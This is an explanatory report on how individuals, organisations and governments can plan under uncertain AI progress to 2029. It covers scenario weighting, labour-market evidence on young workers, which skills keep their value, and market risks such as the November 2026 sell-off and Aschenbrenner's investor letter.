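There is often a middle course between choosing now and waiting. The office worker can build broad expertise, keep some savings and switch to the two-year bet if acceleration becomes clear in 2028. Starting late, she might score 6 under acceleration, compared with 8 for making the bet now and 4 for broad expertise alone. With a 30% chance of acceleration, the option to switch adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to her expected score. It is worth having if the income and effort she gives up to keep it open lower her score by less than that.

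The calculation assumes that she recognises acceleration in time and never switches by mistake. If she has only a 50% chance of recognising it in time, the gain falls to 0.3. If she switches by mistake under continued progress, her score could drop from 7 to about 5. The value of a staged plan therefore depends heavily on the quality of the evidence that triggers the next stage.

Businesses do something similar when they launch a product in one city before deciding whether to sell it nationally. The trial limits the loss if the product fails and produces information that waiting would not. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends writing the adjustment into the policy, such as a safety valve that lets emissions cuts go ahead but limits their cost. A lease with a break clause works the same way, as does an AI software contract that the buyer can end after a year.

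The RAND book warns that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adapting so that they can put off a hard choice or leave it to a successor. It helps to write down in advance what evidence would start the next stage, and a date by which the decision will be made anyway. Some opportunities also require full commitment from the start. For example, investors may refuse to back a founder who plans to keep her old job for two years.

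### Weighting scenarios by influence

So far, the scores have measured how well each option turns out for the office worker. Someone who mainly wants to affect how AI turns out for everyone also has reason to give less weight to scenarios where her work would make little difference, even if they are likely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, separates a scenario's probability from its leverage, meaning the expected impact of a person's efforts if that scenario happens. The scenario's weight for planning is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

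This can favour preparing for early dates. If very capable AI arrives soon, governments will have had little time to prepare and few people will have worked on the problems, so each extra person may matter more. Suppose a person's work matters twice as much under acceleration as in the other trajectories. Acceleration's weight doubles from 30 to 60 while the others' combined weight stays at 70, so acceleration's share of the total becomes 60/130, or 46%. That is just above the 44% crossover, so she would choose the two-year bet even though her forecast hasn't changed. She would switch at any factor above about 1.9.

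A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI comes early. The two-year bet in the table lacks that advantage. If it scored 4 both in a stall and under slower progress, it would overtake broad expertise at 37% instead of 44%. The commenter's claim rests on an impression of how such work has gone, so it is better to work out what would remain useful from a particular project than to assume that the work will carry over.

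The main reply is that people differ in when they have influence. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the example of a student who has just started college and might not have graduated if AGI arrives in 2029, in an interview recorded for the organisation in May 2026. Someone who has spent ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student could therefore do more good by preparing for AGI to arrive later, even at the risk of being too late.

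The next table illustrates this with invented numbers and Todd's lower figure. It assumes that a person with a given level of ability will achieve three times as much under acceleration, because fewer people will be working on the problem.

| | Ability if acceleration comes by 2029 | Ability if it doesn't | Influence under acceleration relative to the rest | Adjusted weight of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
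| New graduate | 1 | 10 | 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 | 11% |
| Senior official | 10 | 12 | 3 × 10/12 = 2.5 | 52% |

Both people give acceleration a 30% chance, but the graduate should plan mostly for the other trajectories and the official should plan slightly more for acceleration. If both used the payoffs in the first table, the graduate would build broad expertise and the official would take the two-year bet, even though they agree about the future.

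Todd's compromise is to plan for dates a little later than the earliest ones. The best year to aim for is when the product of a person's ability to help and the leverage of the work is largest. This happens when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as leverage is falling. Todd instead places it where rising ability crosses falling leverage, which is a useful picture but need not give the same year. If leverage falls 10% a year, a student whose ability grows 30% a year should keep learning for now, while an official whose ability grows 3% a year has little reason to wait.

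Influence is even harder to estimate than probability, and people may overrate it in the scenarios they find most exciting. Forethought argues that the usual case for focusing on early dates leaves out major considerations on the other side, though it says it is not very confident in its own methods. It is also easy to count influence twice. Scores that measure how much good an option would do in each scenario already include influence, so multiplying by it again would be a mistake.

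### Guessed payoffs and missing scenarios

Two decimal places make the expected values look far more exact than they are. Broad expertise leads the two-year bet by 1.04 points. If every score for broad expertise were half a point too high and every score for the bet half a point too low, the lead would shrink to 0.04. Few people could justify giving a 7 rather than a 6.5. It therefore helps to write a low, middle and high score for each entry and check whether the choice holds under the unfavourable ones. It also helps to have somebody who dislikes the plan fill in the scores, because people tend to be generous to the option they already prefer.

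Omitting a scenario can distort a decision more than scoring one wrongly. The four trajectories allow for many possible job markets. The table omits one in which AI systems become good at directing other AI systems while overall progress stays well short of acceleration. Employers would then pay little for people's skill at directing AI, on which broad expertise partly depends. Suppose that in this scenario broad expertise and the routine specialism would each score 1, and the two-year bet would score 7 because the office worker would have built her business before the market changed. If we reduce the other four probabilities proportionally to make room for this scenario, a chance of about 15% is enough to make the bet the better choice. The worst score for broad expertise would also fall from 4 to 1, no better than the worst scores of the other options.

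The original table doesn't show this weakness, because broad expertise passes every test in it. The RAND book therefore advises analysts to include futures that seem implausible and remove them later if closer study rules them out, since including an impossible future does less harm than leaving out a possible one. The most useful futures to add are those in which the favoured plan has high regret. A person without a computer model can search for them by asking someone who chose differently to describe a believable 2029 in which that other choice looks wise and her own does not.

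## Skills and careers that keep their value in most scenarios

Broad expertise, the office worker's best option, works only if employers will still pay for some of what she knows after AI has taken over most of her present tasks. Economists have reason to expect that they will for a while, because when a machine takes over part of a job, the rest can become more valuable until a machine takes over that too.

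### Why the remaining steps gain value

Suppose a report for a client takes four steps: gathering documents, drafting, checking, and agreeing the result with the client. A bad mistake in any of them ruins the report. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model such work by multiplying the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when AI takes over one step, she can spend longer on the others and do them better.

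In this illustrative table, she has eight hours. Two hours on a step gives a quality of 1. Quality rises with the square root of the time spent, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. AI does its steps at a quality of 1.

| Steps she still does | Hours on each | Quality of each | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
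| 0 | – | – | 1 |

When she has one step left, the most an employer would pay her depends on how well AI could do that step. If AI could do it at quality q, the report would be worth 2 with her and q without her, so her day is worth up to 2 − q. Her day is worth up to 2, double its value before automation, while AI can't do the step at all. This falls back to 1 when AI does the step as well as she originally did, and to zero when AI does it twice as well. If her wage is 0.6, she loses all of it once q passes 1.4.

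Many studies rate an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such ratings overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. In one example, a worker can be most valuable when AI does three-quarters of her job.

Where a step falls in a job also affects whether people keep doing it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over several neighbouring ones. It shows that firms don't always give each step to whichever of the person or the AI does it relatively better. One likely reason is that handing work to a person and back takes time. Checking work in the middle of the sequence may therefore be less secure than dealing with the client at the end.

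### Pay and the number of jobs

If each worker produces twice as much, an employer needs half as many workers unless it can sell more. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) says he would file only one tax return a year however cheap filing became. But people took many more taxi rides once Uber made them cheaper and more convenient.

Whether higher productivity adds or removes jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker doubles, the price halves, and e stays constant, employment is multiplied by 2^(e−1), so it falls by 38% when e is 0.3 and rises by 41% when e is 1.5. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an American bank branch from 21 to 13, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for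 two decades before falling after customers began banking online.

When automation takes over part of a job, pay depends on how many people can do the rest. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation raises workers' pay when it removes the easier tasks, because fewer people are qualified for what remains. When it removes the harder tasks, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while pay falls. London's taxi drivers, for example, once had to memorise the city's streets. After apps took over navigation, drivers' pay fell by about 20% and their number tripled, according to Todd's interview with 80,000 Hours.

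Even essential work doesn't guarantee rising pay. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. If tasks are strongly complementary, better machines raise wages by making workers more productive, but also lower wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In the long run the two effects cancel out and wages stop growing.

### What has happened to young workers

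*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most closely watched evidence on jobs, using records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from the American payroll company ADP. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

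Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people but were no more likely than before to dismiss them. The decline was largest in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. In a national survey, the gap was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data.

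Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. Working from home makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, and it is most common in the jobs most exposed to AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work predicted similar falls in the share of new hires going to junior staff. When one of their analyses included both, the estimated effect of AI fell from 1.34 percentage points to 0.41, while the effect of remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42.

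When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same remote-work measure on the payroll data, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and identify juniors by role, whereas the payroll team identifies them by age. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. That is good evidence that something else started the decline, but it explains less of what followed, because the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026. The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that were easier to automate.

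Graduate unemployment gives a weaker signal. Fortune (2026) reports that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in March 2026, compared with 4.2% of all workers. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, which it takes as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. These findings are compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who can't find an office job and works in a café counts as employed.

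AI is probably already reducing the hiring of young people for routine, checkable work, but by much less than 19%. Whether the main cause of the decline is AI or remote work, a job with complex tasks and an experienced colleague in the same room is a better start for a new graduate.

Rost and Stephany's own experiment supports the part about complex tasks. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff time. Half read that the work was standardised, and half that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. These answers are stated intentions, which may change when managers see the prices.

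### Todd's advice and the economists' objections

In June 2025, Todd recommended six groups of skills: using AI to solve real problems, personal effectiveness, leadership, communication and taste, getting things done in government, and complex physical work. He expects a skill to gain value if AI is bad at it, if better AI makes it more useful, if people would buy far more of what it produces, and if others can't learn it quickly. AI is bad at tailoring bespoke Neapolitan suits, but better AI doesn't make that skill more useful, so Todd expects the tailor's pay to rise no faster than average incomes. His main practical advice was to learn to apply AI to real problems, either in your current job or at a growing company that builds AI products.

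Part of that advice assumed that AI would struggle with long, messy tasks. AI has since become much better at long software tasks, but it is still weaker at work that requires judgement, as METR's November tests showed. Messiness has therefore been a better guide than length to which tasks AI struggles with.

In the 80,000 Hours interview of May 2026, Todd kept his four tests but put more weight on what a skill earns now. He wouldn't advise a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber instead, because plumbers' pay might take a long time to catch up. Suppose consulting pays £60,000 and plumbing £40,000. If consultants' pay falls 5% a year and plumbers' rises 3%, plumbers earn as much as consultants after about five years, and the plumber has earned more in total after about ten. If consultants' pay falls 2% a year and plumbers' rises 1%, plumbers take over 13 years to catch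 up. The advice is sound unless office pay falls quickly.

He also recommended staying in work close to AI while that work is gaining value, then moving to "relational" jobs, in which customers want a human. This makes it valuable to be able to learn quickly and change direction. He thought unemployment of around 10% could be quite likely, because an AI system that improves eightfold a year could go from doing 0.5% of a job to 4%, then 32%, then nearly all of it.

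Many labour economists are less convinced that AI is already changing which careers are worth choosing. Lambert and Schindler see the role of remote work as a reason for optimism, because managers can learn to train junior staff who work partly from home. In their view, students need not avoid an occupation just because AI is good at some of it. Employers' hiring plans were also better than feared. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey in which the median American employer planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, after an earlier survey had pointed to a 2.4% cut.

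Economists' data also give mixed support to Todd's guess that firms will employ fewer juniors and more managers of AI agents. In the payroll records, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. But in Rost and Stephany's study, managers expected AI to reduce the hiring of experienced staff, though by less than the hiring of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase the hiring of experienced staff.

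### Eight positions in the four trajectories

The table gives a rough, illustrative rating of how much each skill or position would help someone who has it in 2029. The reasons for the ratings matter more than the ratings themselves.

| | Stall | Slower progress | Continued progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing and checking AI work | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Deep knowledge of a field | High | High | Medium | Low |
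| Judgement and responsibility | High | High | High | Medium |
| Relationships and trust | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Skilled physical work | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Licensed roles | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Savings and ownership of assets | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Ability to retrain | Low | Medium | High | Low |

Skill at directing and checking AI is most valuable while systems produce a lot of work that still contains mistakes. Todd says software engineers now each manage about ten agents, and reviewing the code has become the bottleneck. But if one reviewer can handle what ten engineers used to write, the number of jobs grows only if demand for software rises more than tenfold, far more than the 30% rise in releases so far. The skill loses its value when AI checks AI work better than people do, which could happen even without acceleration.

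A checker also needs to recognize mistakes, which is one reason to learn a field deeply. Knowledge from practice seems safer than knowledge from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work, even after adjusting for education. Deep knowledge doesn't protect workers if companies can record enough of that practice to train a model. Office work is vulnerable to this because computers can log each step.

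Judgement is easier to sell when it comes with responsibility. Courts, clients and insurers usually want a person to answer for a decision, even if AI did most of the analysis. In Rost and Stephany's experiment, managers also rated human oversight as more important for complex tasks, though only by 0.15 points. But most of these jobs could still disappear. If one engineer can sign off designs that used to need 20, the other 19 need new work, even though the law still requires an engineer. If AI progress accelerates, governments might also let AI make decisions that people now have to approve.

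Relationships with customers protect a worker only if customers value that person enough to pay more. People often want a human nanny, nurse or priest, and they may spend more on personal services as they grow richer. But Todd points out that most couples who want classical music at their wedding use a recording because it is so much cheaper. Therapy chatbots became popular even though earlier researchers had expected social skills to resist automation. Friendly service is also easier to learn than most professions, so displaced workers could crowd into it and hold down pay. An adviser whose clients have trusted her for ten years is in a stronger position than someone who offers only friendly service.

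Physical work will take longer to automate because robots lack the huge amounts of training data that language models had. Todd puts robot production in the millions and estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots. If factories made 5 million in the first year and doubled output annually, their total would pass a billion only in the eighth year. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already seen large pay rises, but they would be among the first to suffer in a stall, when companies stopped building data centres. A skilled trade that also serves homes and hospitals is safer.

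A licence limits who may do the work, and professional bodies can lobby to keep AI out. This protects workers most when AI is improving but people don't yet trust it. It protects them less when governments also control demand, as in Britain, where healthcare pay has fallen in real terms over the past decade although demand for care has generally grown. Licensing also fails when a cheaper worker with AI can legally do the same job. Todd suggests that nurses may take over some of doctors' current work, which would be good for nurses and patients but would reduce the value of a medical licence.

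Savings pay for time to look for work or retrain. Someone who spends 80% of her take-home pay saves enough in a year to live on for three months. Under acceleration, income would probably move from workers to the owners of chips, robots and companies, so income from assets would partly replace wages. In a stall, shares in AI companies would probably fall. Someone whose job and savings both depend on AI could lose both at once, so she has good reason to spread her savings widely.

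The ability to retrain is most valuable when jobs change often but not too fast. Research that Rost and Stephany cite found that people with broad skills moved more easily into less automatable occupations, while specialists tended to earn more. Retraining fails when AI improves so fast that it can do most of the new job by the time the worker is trained. In Todd's example of eightfold yearly growth, someone who began a two-year course when AI could do 4% of the new job would finish when AI could do nearly all of it.

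These ratings help to check the office worker's score of 4 for broad expertise under acceleration. If her expertise consists only of directing AI, a score of 1 is more realistic, and the two-year bet scores higher than broad expertise once the probability of acceleration passes 31%, barely above the example's 30%. Clients who trust her and decisions for which she is legally responsible would justify a higher score, so she should spend the next three years acquiring both, along with technical skill.

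### What the strongest acceleration would leave

If AI and robots could do every job better and more cheaply than people, no skill would reliably protect anyone's wages. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) treats this as one of two broad possibilities. In this case, human expertise loses its economic value, and the problem becomes keeping democracy stable when most adults can no longer earn an income from work. In the other, people develop kinds of expertise that nobody can yet imagine, and the main problem is getting workers from old jobs to new ones.

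Wages could boom before that point. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, average wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s as AI becomes able to do everything. If people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising. When AI does the other 99% almost for free, nearly all the value of the finished product can go to whoever supplies the missing part. This is a reason to take bottlenecks seriously. But the result depends on how hard it is to do without that part, which the model represents with a single fixed number, so it is a poor basis for predicting individual salaries.

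Average wages could also rise while most people's wages fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that automation can leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever-growing pay while most people's work loses most of its value. It also finds that if the complexity of human tasks is limited, full automation eventually arrives and wages then collapse, however much people save.

Todd expects that even an unequal society would be so much richer that almost everyone would be better off. That requires people who own little to receive enough of the new wealth. Suppose output grows 100-fold but their share falls from 60% to 0.5%. Their income would then be about a sixth lower than before. If they had no wages, assets or government payments, their income would be zero however rich the economy became. In that case, people's main protection would be what they owned and what their government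 redistributed.

Even so, few people should plan the next three years around it. Even if AI progress accelerates by 2029, AI may not have replaced everyone by 2031, because employers would still need time, chips and robots. People whose work remains a bottleneck might earn more than ever during that period. If they leave in 2027 to avoid a collapse in the 2030s, they could miss their best-paid years.

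### Students, mid-career workers and people near retirement

The closer a worker is to retirement, the more retraining must raise her pay to make up for lost wages. Suppose she is N years from retirement when she starts a two-year, full-time course, and she earns nothing during it. Ignoring fees and interest, her later pay must be higher by at least 2/(N − 2) of her current pay for her to break even.

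| Years before retirement | Pay rise needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| 40 | 5% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 5 | 67% |

The same calculation applies if AI, rather than retirement, ends the skill's useful life. A student who thinks AI will take over a profession in five years should be as reluctant to start a long course for it as someone five years from retirement. But she gives up less income by studying if her current job is about to disappear.

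Most students still have good reason to study for a career that lasts past 2031, because they will probably be able to have one and have had little time to build skills. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that in the United States, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among young workers without degrees and rose among graduates. More graduates in those occupations also became unemployed, so a degree doesn't guarantee a job. A student is better off choosing a field that offers supervised practice during the course and leads to more than one kind of job. For someone equally drawn to a degree and a skilled trade, the case for the trade is stronger than it was ten years ago.

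Mid-career workers already have much of what employers seem to want, including practical knowledge, contacts and a record of responsibility. For most of them, learning to use AI in their present field is a better first step than starting again in a new one, and they can usually do it without a pay cut. The exception is people whose experience consists mainly of routine work. Ten years of checking standard contracts, for example, may be worth little once AI does it reliably. These workers would do better to move towards negotiation, difficult cases or client work while they are still employed.

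For people near retirement, savings matter more than new qualifications. They should learn enough about AI to keep their present job, and try to avoid having to sell investments after a crash. A licence or part-time work for an employer who knows them may be worth more than a higher salary elsewhere. If they plan to live on income from AI shares, a stall in AI progress could hurt them even though they have almost finished working.

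At any age, it helps to have a plan with a main path, a few alternatives and a fallback. An office worker's main path, for example, might be to run AI-assisted contract work for clients she knows. Her alternatives could be procurement and regulatory compliance, which use much of the same knowledge. Her fallback might be nine months of savings and an agreement to do part-time work for a former employer. The alternatives should not all depend on the same assumption, such as AI remaining unreliable, because they would all fail if it turned out to be wrong.

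In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd describes a similar sequence for people who want to work on risks from AI. They spend a few months learning the field, talk to people in it and apply widely for jobs and fellowships. If they get no offers, they spend one or two years building a useful skill elsewhere and then try again, or contribute from the job they already have. He warns that many of these jobs are very competitive, so anyone trying this should arrange a fallback before resigning.

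## Commitments for organisations and governments

Organisations and governments often make commitments that are harder to undo than a career choice. A ministry may need three years to set up a new benefit, and a firm that has redesigned a department around AI can't easily go back. These are structural bets, meaning commitments that are hard to reverse and rest on a lasting feature of the situation. To find features likely to last, a planner can look for developments that occur in most published scenarios and check whether they have already begun.

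### What most scenarios have in common

The Government Office for Science lists findings that appear in most or all of its five scenarios for 2030. Four of them matter most to an organisation planning to 2029.

| Development | In the five scenarios | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | Use grows even where progress slows, though every scenario has some barriers to it | The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months |
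| Automation of routine cognitive work | AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even in the slowest scenario | OpenAI's agents monitored training runs unaided with a 79% success rate |
| Serious cyber risk | Attacks are common in all five, but defenders do much better in some than in others | AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face |
| A few leading developers, with cheaper models close behind | True in most, but many companies and countries compete at the front in Open Frontier | Open models were about four months behind in May |

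Recurrence across the five scenarios is weak evidence by itself, because the same officials wrote them all and none describes a stall. A harder test is whether a development would continue if models stopped improving in 2027. Firms would keep extending their use of existing systems, including to more routine work, and attackers would keep the tools they already had. But the leading developers would probably lose their lead as rivals caught up. It is therefore safer to build on wider adoption, the automation of more routine work and attackers' use of AI than on the leading developers staying ahead.

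Wider use of AI justifies training staff to work with it, but not a fixed timetable for cutting jobs. In Slow Burn, the British scenario with the least disruption, many office workers run several AI agents a day and check on them periodically. In Augmented Growth, where AI is much more capable, they direct whole teams of agents. In both scenarios, organisations need people who can define a problem and judge the result. But in Transformation Economy, agents carry out entire projects and people override them less and less, so a firm that had trained everyone as a checker would have too many checkers.

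Better cyber defence is useful in all five scenarios, including those where defenders keep up with attackers. In Slow Burn, defenders keep up partly because AI helps them find and fix flaws and write software with fewer bugs. An organisation that left its old systems unpatched would benefit little from this. In Open Frontier, AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead. Offline backups and a rehearsed recovery plan would matter more there, because some attacks would succeed whatever the organisation did.

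### Falling prices and open models

The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year, according to a Stanford University estimate cited in an opinion article in The National. Figures like this, including Epoch AI's, usually give the price per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. People disagree about how far the cost of a finished task has fallen, because newer models often write much more text while working through a problem. If the token price falls 19-fold but a model uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only by about half.

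Both measures can be useful. A firm that needs the same simple work done each year, such as sorting invoices, can keep using a small model and benefit from most of the fall in token prices. A firm that always moves to the newest model for its hardest work may save little or nothing. Its total bill may even rise, because people tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper and better. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents by 62% in one month. Organisations can therefore reasonably budget for today's tasks to become cheaper while their total spending on AI rises. The Stanford estimate stops in 2024, so it doesn't show whether prices will keep falling as fast.

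Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limits how long a developer can charge a high price for a given ability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In the British scenarios, the gap narrows greatly by 2030 in Open Frontier but is about 18 months in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, notable developers stop releasing open models because they want to protect their technology and limit misuse.

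How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 130 days, a model four months behind can complete tasks about half as long, and one 18 months behind about one-eighteenth as long. If the doubling time is seven months, the fractions are about two-thirds and one-sixth. A firm whose work is well within the ability of today's models can ignore the lag in either case. It should also be reluctant to pay extra for three years of access to a leading model, since a much cheaper one may be good enough within months.

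A short lag between closed and open models is bad for security because criminals can download open models and remove their safeguards. If the four-month estimate also applies to hacking, defenders have about four months after a closed model shows a dangerous new ability before anyone can run a model that has it. An agency that needs a year to replace vulnerable software would have to start before a closed model shows that ability.

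### Bets that depend on one scenario

Some commitments rely on a trend that looks permanent because it has lasted for several years, such as rising demand for data centres. The National quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI will reach $2.7 trillion in 2026, almost 50% more than in 2025. But two of the five British scenarios include a market correction in 2028, each with a different cause.

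In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and investment falls. Credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, although the largest technology companies survive and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In Open Frontier, customers find that cheap open models are good enough for most purposes, so the companies that built the best closed models lose much of their market value. Firms use AI more than in Slow Burn, but someone who correctly predicted rising use could still have lost a lot of money by investing in the suppliers.

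Betting against data centres is also risky. In Augmented Growth, use of AI grows faster than power grids and data centres can, and organisations have to ration it. An investor who sold everything in 2027 would miss that boom, and a firm that assumed unlimited cheap computing power would have to stop some of its AI projects.

Relying on a single supplier to stay ahead is an even narrower bet. It fits Transformation Economy best, where two American companies hold nearly the whole market and several competitors have collapsed or moved into niche products, but nobody in 2026 can know which two companies those will be. In Take-Off, an American public-private partnership controls the best systems. The United States' closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. A British hospital whose services depended on having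 the newest American model would be in trouble even if its supplier were in the lead.

The stock market gave an early example of these risks after Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, with victories in states where opposition to new data centres had grown. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.52%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of AI regulations*. An index of chipmakers fell more than 12%, and companies in the broader S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value.

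*Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (Lee) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to be added in the United States in 2028. Losing all of it would slow growth considerably but not stop it. If capacity was going to double that year, it would still grow by 70%. The fall in share prices was therefore good evidence that investors had become worried about politics and financing, but much weaker evidence that AI progress was about to stall.

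Companies that rent out AI chips were especially exposed because many depend on borrowed money. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, one of the best known, reached a record, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). The largest technology firms had held up better the day before, when some investors hoped that slower construction would reduce the firms' spending. A delay can therefore hurt companies that sell computing capacity while helping those that have been paying to build it.

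Prices had partly recovered by 1 December. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was still about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The article attributes the November fall partly to a leadership crisis at Nvidia and to circular financing, where AI companies fund their own customers. Anthropic's shares had briefly dropped below their $83 initial public offering price, then risen to almost $111. A pension fund that could wait lost little from such swings, but a firm that had to sell shares in November to pay its bills would have made the loss permanent.

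### Aschenbrenner's letter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages that November. Mint dates it 28 November, but 24 November is more likely, because the Wall Street Journal covered it on the 25th. In the letter, he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He also expects AI to design chips so well that Nvidia loses its advantage over its rivals.

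Leopold Aschenbrenner has a strong interest in people believing his forecasts for Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, the company is one of his fund's largest investments, and his wife is chief of staff to its head, Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, 15 times its current level, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. The article questions whether customers would spend that much. His fund's 28 employees spend about $20 million a year on AI, or over $700,000 each. If everyone at the three largest hedge funds of a certain type spent three times as much, AI companies would earn about $25 billion, or 2% of the $1.2 trillion. Competition from Google or OpenAI could also reduce Anthropic's profits.

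His interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and he was early to predict the huge investment in AI infrastructure. The letter is best read as a detailed account of the acceleration trajectory by someone who would profit from it. It gives a planner useful ideas about what might happen, but little reason to think that trajectory more likely. Rising share prices aren't independent confirmation, because shares in Sharon, a little-known computing provider that the letter recommends, rose more than 50% after it circulated.

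The fund's results show how a bet can fail before anyone knows whether the forecast behind it is right. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 three months later. Someone who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35 left by the end of September.

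Borrowing made the loss much larger. In early July, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*, the fund owned shares worth 1.6 times its capital and had bet against others worth as much as its capital. If, for illustration, the first group fell 30% on average and the second rose 20%, the loss would be 1.6 × 30% + 1 × 20%, or 68% of the fund's capital. The fund actually lost 67% in July and had to sell about $16 billion of shares near the end of the month. An investor who borrows can be forced to sell before 2028 even if their forecast for 2028 is right.

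Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and is hiring a chief risk officer. His new rule, as Dina quotes it, is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The rule is sensible for any organisation. A company that expects AI progress to accelerate can invest heavily in AI, as long as it could still pay its staff and debts if progress stalled.

### Which preparations to make now

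Sarma and colleagues divide public policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some government investments are useful on any timeline, including technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for talking to other countries. These don't depend on a particular kind of AI, so they would still be useful if a new method replaced today's language models. Other measures make sense only on some timelines, such as imposing strict safety requirements immediately if dangerous systems are near, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if they are not.

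The first category is narrower than it seems because, as Sarma and colleagues concede, many such investments would mature too late on the shortest timelines. A research programme that produces its first results in 2033, for example, would be of little use if AI progress accelerated in 2029. A government can reduce this problem by asking for something usable early. A testing team that can examine one model within six months is a better choice than an institute that opens in four years, and the team can later grow into an institute.

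Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence.

| Area | What should set the timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI systems have shown they can do | A system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Research and innovation | Continuous support | Research programmes and skilled staff take years to build, and stopping and restarting is costly |
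| Jobs and training | Observed changes in employment, pay and productivity | Officials can measure these and adjust their response |

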